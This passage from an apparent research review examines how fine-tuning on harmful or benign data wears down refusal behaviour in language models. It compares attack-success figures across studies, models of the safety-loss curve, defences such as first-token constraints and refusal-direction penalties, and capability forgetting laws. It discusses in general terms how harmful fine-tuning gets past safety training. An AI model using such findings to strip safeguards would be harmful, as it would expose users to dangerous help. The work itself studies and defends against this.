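Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strictly training holds that token near its original probability. The two models are identical at the start, so every weight is 1. Suppose training then makes a target token ten times as probable. With β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to 0.02, and training almost stops pushing that token further. With β = 0.1, the setting from the sixth token onward, the weight is still 0.89. For the first token, β was 0.5.

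The researchers combined this constraint with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. They also tried each measure separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates at the end of training.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Warmup only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
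| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

For harmful data, these results are good evidence for the first-token account. Warmup alone made no difference, while the constraint alone cut attack success by two-thirds, and adding warmup cut it further. A weak constraint applied equally to all tokens (β = 0.1) left attack success at 86.2%, so the reduction came from the extra protection of the first five tokens.

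On SAMSum, a benign dataset, the constraint alone did not help, and nearly all the improvement came from warmup. The model still refused almost everything after three epochs, so warmup does not seem to have merely delayed the damage. Most of the drop in refusal on SAMSum therefore seems to come from full-sized steps at the beginning of training, which a different learning-rate schedule can avoid.

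Qi and colleagues also tried to make the alignment deeper. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on data that included 256 harmful requests, with some replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. When the first five tokens of its reply were supplied, the resulting model gave harmful help 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. After ordinary training on SAMSum, its attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. Training on harmful data still raised the rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. Some of this improvement may come simply from the additional safety training rather than from its depth.

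### Refusal inside the model over 1,000 steps

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked both whether a model refused and its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on a small number of directions in the space of these activations. Asif and Amiri identified such directions in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured how the model's response to harmful requests changed during further training.

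| Checkpoint | Alignment with the refusal directions | Strength along them | Drift of the directions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% |

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between an activation and its projection onto the refusal directions, and it equals 1 when the activation lies entirely along them. Strength is the length of that projection. The researchers measured drift by identifying the refusal directions again at each checkpoint and comparing them with the originals. All three measures worsened at every checkpoint. By the end, harmful requests activated the original refusal directions less strongly, and the directions had rotated.

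The activity also became less evenly spread across the refusal directions. In the aligned model, four directions each carried about a quarter of it, but after training, one of them carried almost half. Asif and Amiri argue that this makes refusals more brittle because they depend on fewer directions.

Attack success rose by roughly 3 to 6 points per 100 steps throughout, with no sudden jump. The internal measures changed earlier, with about 43% of the fall in alignment coming in the first 200 steps, compared with 29% of the rise in attack success. The model may have had a margin of safety that shrank before its replies changed, but one run with six checkpoints is weak evidence for that.

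The training conditions are also less clear than in the Llama-2 runs. Asif and Amiri discuss these results as part of their work on harmful training with ten synthetic examples, but they don't label the data for this run or give a learning rate. The final figures match those for representation fine-tuning, which freezes the weights and trains small edits to the activations, so its steps are not comparable with steps that change the weights.

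Asif and Amiri then added a penalty for changing activations along the refusal directions. With the penalty, attack success reached only 12% after 1,000 steps, and alignment fell only to 0.84. This result is stronger evidence than the parallel trends in the table because they intervened on the directions and refusals largely survived.

In separate experiments with benign data, they used LoRA to train two models on GSM8K, then tested each model on three sets of harmful requests.

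| Model after GSM8K training | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary LoRA | 42% | 39% | 46% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with the penalty | 5% | 7% | 6% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary LoRA | 36% | 34% | 39% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the penalty | 3.5% | 5% | 4.2% | 79.3% |

Mathematics was not unusually damaging, since LoRA training on medical questions or general instructions left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with attack success rates between 33% and 39.5%. Training on ten harmful examples did more damage than any of these benign datasets, with rates between 67.5% and 79% across five models. All of these rates were measured after training ended, so they show how much safety the models lost but not how quickly.

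### The claim about five gradient steps

Papers often repeat the claim that benign training breaks refusals within about five gradient steps, and they usually cite *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024). For example, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among its sources for a loss after "only a handful of benign fine-tuning steps".

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained the model on 100 examples for five epochs with a batch size of 20, or 25 steps in all, at a learning rate of 0.00005. They then gave it 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-3.5 score the replies. They did not measure the change step by step.

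Training Llama-2-7B-Chat for 25 steps on random Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 13.0%, and random Dolly examples raised it to 8.2%. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 8.6 and 5.0 points, so some runs probably raised the rate very little. Random Alpaca examples had a larger effect on other models, with rates of 25.9% for Llama-3-8B, 28.8% for Llama-2-13B and 34.2% for Gemma-7B.

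He and colleagues reported some runs of a single epoch, which is five steps at a batch size of 20. But they trained these models on examples picked as the most or least likely to weaken refusals. After five steps, attack success was 48.8% for the most damaging examples and 7.3% for the least damaging. After five epochs on the same kinds of examples, the rates were 54.8% and 6.5%.

The claim is therefore right for a deliberately chosen set of benign examples, where five steps did about nine-tenths as much damage as five epochs. The study has no five-step result for randomly chosen data, which is closer to what most developers would use. The ten-step results on SAMSum and SQL Create Context are better evidence that refusal falls quickly under ordinary benign training.

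### Aligned models that keep refusing

Some models barely change. In a control run for *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. A language model rated its replies to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after 250 steps. An average that rounds to 1.00 means at most two of the 520 replies scored above 1.

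This was a single run on one set of requests, but plain Alpaca data had little effect in the study's other comparisons either. After 300 steps, the average AdvBench score was 1.13 for the same model, 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The two Llama models scored somewhat higher, between 1.36 and 1.69, on two other test sets, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. AdvBench alone may therefore understate the effect of training, although the models could already have scored above 1 on those two tests before training.

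*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a result similar to that of *Safety Offset Learning*. The paper describes three LoRA runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with 75 steps on 400 benign conversations. On 40 harmful requests, the model's average score stayed at 0.12 on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful help.

The same benign training sharply raised the harmfulness scores of four models whose safety training had instead used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. Before the benign training, these two had looked at least as safe as Llama 3 8B Instruct, so a low initial harmfulness score is a poor predictor of how long refusals will last.

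### How general the early fall is

Harmful data greatly reduced refusal in every model that these researchers trained in the ordinary way, but only the Llama-2 run shows this happening within six steps. With benign data, the size and timing of the drop vary too much to summarize as a single number of steps.

Results for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K vary widely between studies. In Qi and colleagues' study, attack success was 3.3% after three epochs on the dataset. In He and colleagues' study, it was 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points, after 25 steps on 100 random GSM8K problems. He and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5 times as high, a smaller batch, different harmful requests and a different judge, any of which could have contributed to the higher rate.

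Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept refusing throughout the 250 steps for which Wang and colleagues trained it with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, however, attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in 25 steps. Training on 5,000 examples did not raise it further.

Model family may matter too. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the aligned Gemma-7B went from 1.8% to 2.0% on SAMSum, but its learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's. A fall can also start slowly and speed up later, as it did when Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*.

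Refusal can therefore fall within the first few steps of training on benign data, depending on the model and the training setup. This seems most likely when the first updates are large and the new answers begin very differently from the model's usual replies. The evidence for this comes mainly from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. For newer models, these studies mostly report results after 25 steps or more, which can't show whether refusal fell in the first five.

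## Mathematical models of the safety curve

Most of the experiments described so far measured refusals at only a few points in a training run. A mathematical model can suggest what happens between those points. Two papers from 2026 derive such models. One predicts that safety barely changes at first and then falls faster and faster, while the simplest form of the other predicts an S-shaped decline. Measurements of how language models' weights move during benign fine-tuning give a partial check on both.

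### Curvature and the Fisher information matrix

Curvature describes how steeply a behavior's loss rises as the weights move away from their starting values. Imagine a model with only two weights, sitting at the bottom of a valley whose height is the loss of safety. If the valley is steep in one direction and nearly flat in the other, the loss might be:

loss of safety ≈ ½ × (100a² + 0.01b²)

Here a and b are the changes in the two weights. Changing the first weight by 0.1 causes a loss of 0.5, while the same change in the second causes a loss of 0.00005. Training could therefore move the second weight a long way without much harm.

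For a real model, the same approximation is:

loss of a behavior ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Δθ is the list of all the weight changes, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which holds the curvature for every pair of weights. To calculate F, researchers take the gradient of the logarithm of an answer's probability, multiply every pair of its entries, and average the products over many prompts and answers. The entries of F are large for weights that strongly affect the answers' probabilities. Researchers can also use F to find the directions of greatest curvature, which usually combine many weights. The full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, so they estimate it for one part of the network at a time.

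An example with one parameter shows where the quadratic approximation is inaccurate. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p and otherwise complies. The Fisher information for the log-odds of refusing is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 at p = 98% and 0.25 at p = 50%. If training lowers the refusal probability from 98% to 50%, the log-odds fall by 3.89, and the quadratic formula gives a loss of 0.15. The exact loss, measured as the KL divergence from the original model, is 0.60. The formula underestimates the loss because it uses the curvature at 98%, and the curvature rises as p falls toward 50%.

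### A path that bends toward unsafe weights

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the quadratic approximation to explain why benign training damages safety at all. They measure safety by the average log-probability of the ideal answers, and they assume that the aligned model already gives those answers with exactly the right probabilities, so this measure starts at its maximum.

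Suppose safety depends on 100 sharply curved directions in a model with 3 billion weights. A random change to the weights would have, on average, only one thirty-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Benign training should then be almost harmless if its updates were random, but they follow the gradient of the new task. Springer and colleagues show how such updates can reach the sensitive directions even if the first one avoids them. They call the combination of three properties the Alignment Instability Condition:

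- Safety depends mainly on a few sharply curved directions.
- The new task's gradient at the start of training has almost no component along them.
- The curvature of the new task's loss turns the gradient toward them as the weights move.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let x be a weight that matters only for the new task and y a weight that matters for safety, with a safety loss of 50y². Let the new task's loss be −x − xy. At the starting point, x = y = 0, the gradient of the new task's loss lies entirely along x, so training initially changes only x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers this loss, so training starts to change y too.

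If t is training time (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps), then x grows as t and y as t²/2. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 raises y from 0.005 to 0.02 and the safety loss from 0.00125 to 0.02, a 16-fold increase in the loss.

In the general result, displacement into the sensitive directions also grows as t². The loss depends on the square of that displacement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling a short training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. If the first gradient points partly into the sensitive directions, displacement grows as t and the loss as t², so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 4.

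The proof of the t⁴ result has a weak point because the error in its quadratic approximation can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short times. This matters if the valley bends. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight example is 50(y − x²/2)² instead of 50y². The curvature at the starting point is unchanged and all three properties still hold, but the valley floor now bends the same way as the training path. The loss then grows as t⁸, and at t = 0.2 it is about 0.000002 instead of 0.02.

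In an appendix, Springer and colleagues let the sensitive directions rotate during training. The t⁴ result then holds only if the path's bending outweighs the rotation. The three properties alone therefore don't guarantee the result, which is a prediction about only some training runs.

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of this theory. They first estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 numbers for each part of the network. A few directions accounted for most of the curvature, as the theory requires.

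They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each run. The score is ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the measured weight change, and it estimates how far training moved the model in directions that matter for safety. They compared it with the average harmfulness of the models' replies to AdvBench requests, rated from 1 to 5. The table gives the harmfulness scores for some of the datasets.

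| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the benign datasets from the more damaging ones. However, it missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples, chosen for their similarity to harmful data, that raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Two LoRA runs on Llama also left harmfulness essentially unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the damage is inevitable.

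None of these tests examined the exponent. Springer and colleagues compared models before and after training and did not fit a curve to safety over time. Calculating the overlap score also requires the final weight change, so the score can help explain damage after a run but can't predict it from the starting model alone.

Other measurements partly support the theory. Guo and colleagues also found that safety curvature is concentrated, with the steepest direction in each part of the network accounting for about half of the measured curvature on average. But additional safety training had made the model about 100 times flatter across most layers, possibly because a model already confident in its refusals has small gradients on them, as in the p(1 − p) example.

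After benign training on 100 examples, the curvature in one part of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2, while many middle layers became flatter still. A calculation that keeps the starting curvature fixed could be badly wrong after such a change. (How safety curvature compares with the curvature for knowledge is a separate question, which the same experiments also address.)

Some evidence also suggests that gradients turn toward safety-relevant directions during training. When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples, interference between the training updates and the model's refusal directions rose sharply. They measured the interference in the model's activations and used harmful data, so the result doesn't show that benign gradients turn the same way.

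### An S-shaped decline

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) directly models the probability that an LLM's complete answer is aligned, meaning acceptable. The alignment score is the average of this probability. The paper derives how a small change in the logits, the scores for each possible next token, changes this probability. At every point in an answer, the effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer will turn out to be aligned.

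The factor is small when the outcome is nearly certain. A small push changes the probability far less at p = 98% than at p = 50%, because at 98% almost every possible continuation is already a refusal.

If training pushes the log-odds down at a constant rate c, the probability follows:

dp/dt = −c × p(1 − p)

When the log-odds fall in a straight line, by c per step, p falls at a rate of 0.0196c per step at p = 98% and 0.25c at p = 50%, which is 12.8 times as fast. With c = 0.05, p takes 34 steps to fall from 98% to 90%, another 44 to reach 50%, 44 more to reach 10%, and 34 more to reach 2%. Plotted against steps, p follows an S-shaped curve.

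This equation leaves out part of the theory. Huang and colleagues split the push into a driving force and a rebound force. The driving force depends on whether the training answers look more like the model's aligned answers or its unaligned ones. The rebound force opposes whatever state the model is in, and is stronger when the model's current answers are less varied.

The simplest version of their formula represents variety with the sum of the squared token probabilities. This sum is 1 if the model always opens a refusal with the same token, and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. At p = 98%, the force pushing the model away from refusal is then roughly ten times as strong if it always uses the same token. This could make models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, which nearly always refuse in the same few words, easier to disrupt.

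Adding the rebound force can change the shape of the curve. Suppose aligned and unaligned answers are equally varied, the rebound strength is s, and the theory treats training and test prompts as alike. The equation becomes:

dp/dt = −p(1 − p) × [c + s(2p − 1)]

If c is half of s, the rebound nearly triples the speed of decline at p = 98%. It has no effect at 50%, and below that it slows the decline, which stops at 25%. The theory can therefore produce both a steeper start and a plateau, depending on the strength of the two forces.

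Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in a large language model, so they looked for behavior that fit the theory. They briefly trained base models on general instructions, trained them to answer safely, and then trained them on unsafe or ordinary data. In one experiment, they varied how similar the safe answers were. Models trained on more uniform answers lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. This also happened when the later training used ordinary Alpaca data.

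Huang and colleagues rightly describe these results, which are averages over three random seeds, as consistent with the theory. However, they did not test whether p(1 − p) gives the right speed at each point of the curve. Most of the models they trained to be safe had no earlier safety training, so the results may not carry over to commercial chat models that have been through several stages of it. The derivation also assumes that the influence of one example on another stays relatively stable during training, which is more plausible for a short run on limited data than for a long one.

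### How weights drift in real training runs

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* found its unsafe directions by training copies of an aligned model on unsafe answers and taking the overall weight change as a "danger direction". It obtained a "safety direction" in a similar way, using preference optimization on safe answers. To check both directions, it moved the original model's weights along each one. Safety fell steadily along the danger direction and rose along the safety direction.

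They then fine-tuned three aligned models separately on 5,000 examples from Dolly and 5,000 from Alpaca, using LoRA with a low learning rate of 0.000005 for ten epochs, or about 6,250 steps at a batch size of 8. In all six runs, the weights moved steadily along the danger directions, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or became slightly negative. Benign training seems to have changed the weights in a way that resembles unsafe training, without directly reversing the safety training.

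Safety declined at a different pace from this drift. Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat lost safety slowly at first and then much faster on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern on Dolly, but its safety declined more evenly on Alpaca.

The drift does not look like t² growth. In the Qwen3-8B run on Dolly, movement along the danger directions was fast at first and later slowed. This isn't a direct test of Springer and colleagues' prediction, because the danger directions are not the steepest directions of a Fisher matrix. The runs also used AdamW, which rescales the gradients, and a shrinking learning rate would slow the drift too. Any early t² phase could also have been too short to see on a plot of thousands of steps.

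Runs with different amounts of Alpaca data suggest that the quadratic approximation fails as drift increases. With 3,000 examples, Qwen3-8B's weights moved about 8 units along one danger direction and its safety score ended at 3.8. With 50,000 examples, they moved about 12 units and the score ended at −0.3. If both runs began near 5.0, as the Dolly run did, 1.5 times the drift caused about 4.4 times the loss, whereas a quadratic relationship would give 2.25 times. However, the safety score comes from a reward model, and equal differences in the score may not represent equal losses of safety.

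The researchers also used the directions to estimate the risk of each example by calculating whether a single training update on it would move the model more toward danger than safety. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples with high risk scores gave an attack success rate of 71.3%, compared with 2.6% for 1,000 with low scores. In Huang and colleagues' terms, two benign datasets of the same size can exert very different driving forces, so a single value of c can't describe benign fine-tuning in general.

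### Why a smooth decline can look sudden

A refusal score can collapse within a few training steps even if the model's probabilities change smoothly, much as the refusal rate in the earlier example fell unevenly while refusal margins fell steadily. At temperature 0, a model choosing between a refusing opening and a compliant one always picks the more probable, so a drop in refusal probability from 51% to 49% takes it from always refusing to never refusing.

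Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. Their log-odds of refusal start evenly spread between 2.5 and 3.5, and training lowers each by 0.05 per step.

| Step | Average log-odds of refusing | Average probability of refusing | Refusal rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% | 100% |
| 40 | 1.0 | 73% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 62% | 100% |
| 60 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | −0.5 | 38% | 0% |
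| 80 | −1.0 | 27% | 0% |

The measured refusal rate stays at 100% for 50 steps and reaches zero 20 steps later, although the log-odds fall at the same speed throughout. With a wider spread of starting log-odds, the measured rate would fall more gradually.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this kind of argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. If a task requires L correct tokens in a row, and each is correct with probability q, the chance of success is about q^L. In one collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the correct option is the most probable. When they rescored one family of models with a measure based on probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

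The same arithmetic applies to harmful answers. If an answer requires five compliant opening tokens, raising the probability of each from 50% to 70% raises the chance of all five from 3% to 17%. Raising each to 90% increases the chance of all five to 59%.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a "safety basin" in four open models. Peng and colleagues moved each model's weights in random directions and tested it on 80 harmful requests. Refusals stayed near their original level for small changes and then collapsed almost like a step, while capability declined gradually. Scoring probably contributes to this shape. The main tests used deterministic replies and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain keywords, so each request could only pass or fail. The basin also appeared with other safety measures, but deterministic replies can still switch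 abruptly from refusal to compliance, however a judge scores them.

The same applies to the two-phase declines in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. The paper's safety score is continuous, but the model that generated the replies always output the most probable token.

Still, some sudden changes are not caused by the scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Gu and colleagues in which sharp changes in how models learned facts also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure. Those results concern model size and the mix of training data, but they give researchers a reason to measure refusal probabilities before dismissing a safety collapse as a scoring artifact.

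### How to tell the curves apart

The simplest test is to double a short training time and compare the loss of safety. The proposed curves give different answers.

| Proposed curve | Effect of doubling a short training time | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient first avoids the sensitive directions | Lower bound on the loss grows 16 times | Outside the theory's range |
| Gradient overlaps with them from the start | Loss grows 4 times | Outside the theory's range |
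| S-curve with a constant push | Loss grows a little more than 2 times | Fastest at 50%, then slower |
| Steep start, then plateau | Loss grows less than 2 times | Little further change |

The S-curve is almost straight at first because Huang and colleagues don't assume the aligned model is at a perfect optimum. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the last shape and attributes it to the much larger volume of pre-training data.

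Existing measurements show less than a 16-fold increase when training steps double, but they aren't a fair test of the t⁴ result. In Qi and colleagues' run on harmful data, the rise in attack success grew by a factor of 3.6 between two and four steps. In Asif and Amiri's run, it grew by a factor of 2.5 between 100 and 200 steps, and by 1.6 between 200 and 400. Harmful training probably overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, so the t⁴ result wouldn't apply. Both studies also counted harmful replies instead of measuring log-probabilities.

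These runs don't fit an S-curve with a constant push either. In Qi and colleagues' run, the log-odds of a harmful answer rose less over each successive pair of steps. In Asif and Amiri's run, they rose by about 0.5 in each of the first two 100-step blocks, then by less than 0.2 per 100 steps. A weakening push is plausible, since the gradient shrinks as a model learns its new training answers.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make one shape look like another. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, 5,000 examples did no more damage than 100, which looks like a steep drop and then a plateau. With LoRA, attack success was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, which looks like a slow start. Both could be parts of the same S-curve at different speeds, because 25 steps of full fine-tuning might cover most of the decline.

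A better experiment would score the model after each of the first few dozen training steps, on a continuous scale rather than with a yes-or-no judgment. A suitable measure is Guo and colleagues' refusal–compliance margin, which is the logit of the most probable refusal token minus the logit of the most probable compliance token at the first position of the reply. This margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a constant push would make it fall in a straight line. Guo and colleagues compared the margin before and after fine-tuning but did not track it step by step.

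Testing the t⁴ result also requires measuring the log-probability of complete safe answers and the distance the weights have moved along the steepest Fisher directions. On a log-log plot, the early loss of log-probability should have a slope of about 4 and the distance a slope of about 2. The learning rate should stay constant during each run, since warmup alone would make any decline start slowly. Researchers could also repeat the run at several learning rates. If the curves match when plotted against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, their apparent differences in shape would mostly be differences in speed.

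## How knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following decline

When a language model keeps training, its factual knowledge usually declines slowly, its scores in mathematics and logic often rise, and its instruction-following scores can fall by dozens of points. In some cases the model still has the knowledge but no longer gives it in the form the test requires.

### The 2024 forgetting law

Damjan Kalajdzievski fitted an early equation for capability loss in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. Kalajdzievski used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat for 260 steps, with a batch size of 32, on either OpenOrca or News. OpenOrca contains instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and News was made from 100 web articles published after the model's pre-training. Kalajdzievski also varied the size of the LoRA matrices, which changed the number of trained weights.

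Forgetting in this study means how badly the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's choice of next token on Wikipedia text. The measure counts every change, so a corrected mistake can raise it as much as a lost fact. The fitted law has this form:

forgetting = C − K × [(a/W)^α + (b/t)^β]^ρ

W is the number of trained weights, t is the number of update steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to each dataset. As t grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises more and more slowly toward a ceiling, C. For OpenOrca, α is 0.035, β is 0.147 and ρ is 7.69, so doubling the steps closes at most 54% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, and doubling the trained weights closes at most 17%.

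The law accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 98% on News. It leaves out the first 50 steps, when the learning rate was still warming up. In Qi and colleagues' runs, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its safety in well under 50 steps, so the law doesn't cover what happened to knowledge over that period. It also can't describe a recovery, because the forgetting it predicts can only rise.

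A simpler, linear relationship between forgetting and the loss on the new data fits almost as well. Each drop of 0.1 in that loss came with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 on OpenOrca and about 0.11 on News. Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights without accepting worse performance on the new task.

Accuracy on the harder ARC science questions fell substantially during training on News but much less during training on OpenOrca, which contains many worked examples of reasoning. Refusals, however, fell more with OpenOrca. The original model refused 32 of 50 AdvBench requests, compared with 24 after training on News and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

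This comparison is small and covers refusals only before and after training. The refusal count before training is also oddly low, since the same model gave no harmful answers to AdvBench requests in tests by He and colleagues.

### Later fits with model size and dataset size

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on its pre-training text. They pre-trained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and computer code. Their law is:

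loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

N is the total number of weights in the model, D is the number of distinct tokens in the new dataset, and p is the share of pre-training text mixed into the fine-tuning data. A, B, E, α and β are constants for each kind of text.

The fitted constants imply that training on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, with no pre-training text, raises loss by about 0.7 for the smallest model and 0.1 for the largest. Mixing in 1% pre-training text cuts the smallest model's rise to about 0.2, with little effect on how well it learns the papers. This weakens Kalajdzievski's pessimistic conclusion, because changing the training data can reduce forgetting even where early stopping can't.

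The two laws concern different kinds of size, so they don't necessarily conflict. Kalajdzievski changed the number of trainable weights added to one model and found that more trained weights meant more forgetting. Bethune and colleagues changed the size of the whole model and found that larger models forget less.

Within a run, the loss on pre-training text rose steadily. D is the size of the dataset rather than the number of training steps, because the researchers took each model at the point where it best predicted unseen text of the new kind. Models trained on larger datasets took longer to reach that point. The exponent β ranged from 0.10 to 0.48, so doubling the dataset increased the main forgetting term by only 7% to 39%.

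The law's average error was 0.49%, and it stayed below 1% when the researchers used small models to predict larger ones. These are percentages of the total loss, and forgetting is only part of that loss, so the percentage error in the predicted forgetting is larger. None of the models had been aligned, and the results don't show whether instruction-following or refusals would follow the same law.

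### What widely used models lost and gained

A rise in loss on general text doesn't show which abilities have declined. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after a stage of training, using 12 public benchmarks divided into nearly 100 subjects. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong (lost) and from wrong to right (gained), correcting for lucky guesses. The table gives five of their results, with the percentage of questions lost followed by the percentage gained.

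| Model after training | Starting model | Culture | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 10.9 / 17.0 | 7.3 / 19.3 | 10.8 / 11.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Base | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 1.5 / 22.5 | 5.4 / 10.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Instruction-tuned | 12.1 / 5.7 | 5.7 / 13.1 | 7.2 / 13.8 | 6.6 / 11.5 | 7.7 / 9.1 |
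| OpenThinker3-7B | Instruction-tuned | 16.4 / 4.0 | 5.6 / 20.0 | 5.2 / 17.2 | 4.1 / 14.7 | 8.4 / 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Instruction-tuned | 21.8 / 5.1 | 11.9 / 5.0 | 14.3 / 13.7 | 16.6 / 10.4 | 17.7 / 6.7 |

Most models had low to moderate losses overall, and many gained more correct answers in mathematics and logic than they lost. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, had the largest net gain in mathematics of the five. Some of these gains probably come from better use of knowledge the models already had, since base models often need carefully written prompts to produce answers that an instruction-tuned model gives when asked directly.

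The heavy losses in culture and knowledge depend on a few unusual tests. The culture category has only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The knowledge category mixes general facts with reading comprehension and counting objects. Most of MMLU's factual subjects fall under liberal arts or science. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost only 7.6% of answers in liberal arts while gaining 9.8%, and lost only 5.9% in science while gaining 15.1%. Two of the three models in the table that started from an instruction-tuned model also gained more in the knowledge category than they lost.

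The amount and breadth of the training data seem to matter, although Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for large datasets. Small reasoning datasets caused little forgetting, especially in larger models. The s1.1 model with 7 billion parameters lost 7.7% of answers, compared with 5.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 3.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on code alone caused more forgetting, as in the Nemotron results.

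### Why earlier studies found more forgetting

Many earlier experiments found much larger losses. In one by Luo and colleagues, which Kalajdzievski cites, continual training reduced a model's accuracy on MMLU's social science questions from 36.2% to 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Harmon and colleagues note that continual-learning studies often train a model on a series of narrow tasks, while developers usually train on broad mixtures. Developers also have a reason to discard runs that badly damage a model, so a sample of popular released models may understate how often fine-tuning causes such damage.

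Measured forgetting also depends on the prompt. When Harmon and colleagues gave models specialized in code the same direct prompts as instruction-tuned models, the code models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. They often surrounded their answers with code, which made the answers hard to find. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they showed much less forgetting. Counting answers one by one finds more forgetting than comparing averages, so that method doesn't explain the milder results.

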